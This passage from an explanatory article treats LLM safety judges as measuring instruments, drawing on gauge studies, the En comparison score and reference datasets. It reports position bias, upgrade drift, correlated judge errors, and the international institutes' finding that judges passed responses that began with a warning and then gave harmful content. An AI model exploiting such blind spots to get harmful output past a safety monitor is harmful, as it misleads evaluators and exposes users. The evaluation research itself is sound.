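Qwen2.5 passed the identical-answer test under both instructions, but under the strict ones it often called a tie when one answer was better. A judge that always called a tie would pass this test perfectly without ever identifying the better answer. With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate in the table of choosing the better answer, but it failed the identical-answer test. Two errors in 102 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 6.0%, which exceeds the 5% limit that Usami and colleagues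 had set. Even zero errors in 102 show only that the true rate is probably below 2.9%.

The test also has to separate ordinary text from faulty input. Llama-3.1-8B returned a tie for all 40 pairs of identical text, but returned a winner in all 80 comparisons of two empty or blank answers. Pooling these gives a false preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for identical text and 100% for empty or blank answers.

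Another model put formatting marks around 34% of its verdicts, so the software that read the verdicts rejected those ones as invalid. Usami and colleagues therefore treat the model, its instructions and settings, the software that reads its verdicts and the server as one instrument. Changing any of these creates a new instrument that needs its own test.

### Steady but wrong

A judge can be highly repeatable and still biased, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports such judges in a study of about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. The tests for consistency and bias presented each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in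 both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less biased, with self-agreement of 0.988 and one position winning 62.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias, so a developer can avoid the problem by choosing the right judge.

Norman and colleagues recommend running a judge at least three times, presenting the answers in both orders, and using two benchmarks of different kinds. A single benchmark can mislead. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th among the 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another. A harm judge that labels one response at a time can't be biased by the order of the answers, but it could just as consistently favour other irrelevant features, such as a polite opening.

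Some reliability statistics hardly describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points. KR-20, a statistic from educational testing, measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so treating KR-20 as the judge's reliability would give a perfect judge almost the same score. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how varied the answers were.

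Gauge studies can mislead in the same way if engineers report the gauge's error as a share of the total variation. The 0.05 mm error from the earlier example accounts for 3% of the variance in a batch of parts whose widths have a standard deviation of 0.30 mm, but 50% in a batch with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, even though the gauge is equally good in both cases.

Several judges can also agree on a wrong answer. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adapted gauge studies to find doubtful panel verdicts without human labels. Each judge chooses between answers A and B, and where possible does so again under changed conditions, such as swapped answers or stricter instructions. They model the log-odds that judge *j* gives to answer A on item *i* under condition *c*:

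log-odds = *a_j q_i* + *b_j* + δ_c + κ_jc + remaining error

Here *q_i* is the panel's shared preference, *a_j* is how strongly the judge follows it, and *b_j* is the judge's general leaning towards A. δ_c is the effect of the changed condition on the whole panel, and κ_jc is the extra effect on that judge. An item gets a high risk score if the panel's preference is weak, if a judge's confidence is low or doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts predict, or if changing the conditions shifts the probabilities a lot.

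| Benchmark | Panel's error rate, all items | Half with the lowest risk scores | Same, best of four simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |

The risk scores help to decide which verdicts people should check, although simpler methods provide most of the benefit. None of these benchmarks tests safety. The model also has no access to the truth, because *q_i* is only the panel's consensus. If all the judges share an error and it persists under all the changed conditions, the verdict will look reliable. Gauge studies have the same limit, so metrologists also check the gauge against a reference.

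### A new version of the judge

Developers often replace judges because newer models are more capable or because a provider withdraws an old one. A score can then change even though the responses have stayed the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested how much an upgrade improves a judge by running four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on the same four datasets.

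The second-smallest Qwen3 was 61.7% accurate on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, compared with 46.3% for the smallest. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between these two sizes was significant on two datasets, and no other step up in size made a significant difference on any. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest. Newer MiniMax releases did not reliably improve on previous ones, and the latest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

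An upgrade can shift the estimated harm rate even when the new judge is better. Suppose a new version of the judge in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.93, instead of 0.85 and 0.95. Youden's J rises from 0.80 to 0.88. On the same responses, the new version flags 14.7% instead of 12%. Correcting that figure with the new version's error rates still gives a harm rate of 8.75%, but correcting it with the old version's error rates gives 12.1%. If the developer released a new chatbot in the same month, the rise would appear to come from the chatbot.

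To avoid this, the developer can run both judges on the same responses before retiring the old one, as NIST did with its hardness blocks when it replaced its machine. People also need to label enough texts to measure the new judge's error rates.

Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models silently, and Zhu and Zhang found that none of the technical details providers return with each answer predicted how stable the answers were. A developer can watch for changes by running the judge on the same 400 harmless texts every week, much as NIST kept remeasuring its own check thermometers. If 2% of the labels, or 8 labels, change at random between runs, the number of false alarms typically changes by √8, or about 3. A rise from 20 to 28 false alarms, which lowers specificity from 95% to 93%, would therefore be noticeable, but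 it would be hard to distinguish from sampling error if the developer used 400 new texts each week.

Using several judges at once gives less protection than their number suggests. Yang and colleagues asked the same model for several verdicts and took the majority. The correlation between the verdicts' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax on LLMBar. With a correlation of 0.7, five votes contain about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 1.3 independent ones. Panels of judges from different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The three judges in the table of test designs would therefore help less if they favoured the same systems.

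### Joint tests between governments

In November 2024 several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when it refocused on the science of measurement, according to its paper *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its members agree that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and that uncertainty estimates are critical.

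Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have tested AI systems together three times. For the second test, they gave prompts in ten languages to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, but people who knew the languages found errors in the scores. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of responses on which the judge and the human annotators disagreed.

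| Language | Disagreement between judge and annotators |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Repeat runs do not reveal this kind of consistent error.

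The 2025 summary links the errors to languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which models have less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese had the most disagreement and Kiswahili had little. The annotators may also have differed. Each institute labelled one to three languages, so the comparison resembles a gauge study in which every operator measures different parts. If the Japanese annotators were stricter than the others, the judge would look worse in Japanese without making more mistakes. To separate the two effects, annotators from different institutes would have to label some of the same responses.

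The institutes sometimes measured different things. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright. A prompt meant to test whether a model would violate the poem's copyright therefore did not test for this in their evaluation.

In the third exercise, members tested AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that members had added the second judge after the earlier exercise to assess judges' performance more reliably. Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's labels for the English data, which comes closer to a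 comparison between laboratories.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, which gives advice on automated grading. It advises evaluators to check a judge against human labels on a representative sample, look for bias and report uncertainties. It also advises them to record the model's version and provider, keep logs of the judge's verdicts, and use the same criteria and judges for every system they compare. This last step removes one source of differences, but the same judge can still make different errors on different systems, as earlier examples showed.

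The advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on AI evaluation, which the Network cites as an initial public draft. The NIST guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, including refusal tests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most uses of safety judges fall into these excluded groups, but the advice on checking a judge still applies to them.

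### A shared reference set

Metrologists would add a set of samples with known properties for every institute to measure. ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), known as ISO 33406, gives guidance on making such samples for class properties such as species. It covers how to state the uncertainty of a class and how to establish its traceability, which can rest on documents that prove where a material came from. Davis, Possolo and colleagues (2024), in *International Standard ISO 33406*, describe the standard as guidance that may later lead to formal requirements.

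A labelled dataset could serve as a reference material for judges. The certificate for one text might read: "Harmful under version 3 of the policy; 18 of 20 trained annotators agreed; labelled in March 2026 under protocol B." The texts would have to resemble the responses the judges normally label, or the results would not apply to those responses. Text does not spoil as blood samples do, but developers can train their judges on it once it is public, so the institute in charge would have to keep the texts private and replace any that leaked.

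Each institute would label the texts and return a harm rate with its expanded uncertainty. Two such results can be compared with the score from the hardness comparison, which metrologists call *E*n:

*E*n = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the results and *U*₁ and *U*₂ their expanded uncertainties. A score beyond ±1 signals disagreement.

Suppose the developer reports a harm rate of 8.75% ± 3.1 points for a chatbot and an institute reports 14% ± 3.0 points. Before rounding, the developer's uncertainty is 3.13 points, so the score is:

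−5.25 / √(3.13² + 3.00²) = −1.21

The results disagree, and the developer and the institute should look for the cause. One of them may have the wrong error rates for its judge, or they may have read the policy differently.

Suppose that both add the 1.44 points of definitional uncertainty from the strict and loose readings of the policy. The expanded uncertainties grow to 4.26 and 4.16 points, and the score becomes −0.88. The results now count as agreeing, although neither harm rate has changed and nobody has found out why they differ. The wider intervals accurately reflect how vague the policy is, but in this comparison they hide a problem that the two sides could solve.

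To find the cause, both could report a rate for each reading. The developer's rates are 6% on the strict reading and 11% on the loose one. If the institute gets 7% and 14%, the gaps are 1 and 3 points, so the original disagreement came mainly from how the two sides read the policy. If it gets 11% and 17%, the gaps are 5 and 6 points, and something is probably wrong with a judge or its calibration. (With uncertainties like those above, the larger gaps give scores beyond ±1 and the smaller ones do not.)

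The formula also assumes that the two results have independent errors. If both sides use the same judge and calibration set, they share most of the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and it nearly cancels in the difference between the results. With 2,000 responses on each side, the score for 8.75% and 14% is then about −1.9 instead of −1.21, because most of the remaining uncertainty is sampling error in the flag rates. A shared judge can also make both results wrong by the same amount, in which case they still agree. A good comparison therefore needs a reference value from carefully trained annotators, as well as several different judges.

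### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

National metrology institutes already organise comparisons like these for physical quantities, and the UK's institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has begun to work on AI. On 29 January 2026 the British government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL. NPL said the centre's purpose is to develop scientifically sound ways to check AI systems for risks before they affect businesses or the public, and to help companies bring them to market.

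The Centre officially launched on 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes a three-part programme covering the science of measuring AI, support for companies that test new methods, and coordination between the organisations involved. The planned work includes ways to define what a test measures and to quantify its uncertainty. Two of the scheduled talks were about AI "measurement protocols", and a deputy director of the UK AI Security Institute was on one of the panels.

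The Centre has published little so far. In March NPL released *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a scientific meeting from October 2025. NPL researchers had already written about uncertainty in classifiers. Neither a measurement protocol for safety judges nor a labelled reference set for comparing them seems to be public yet.
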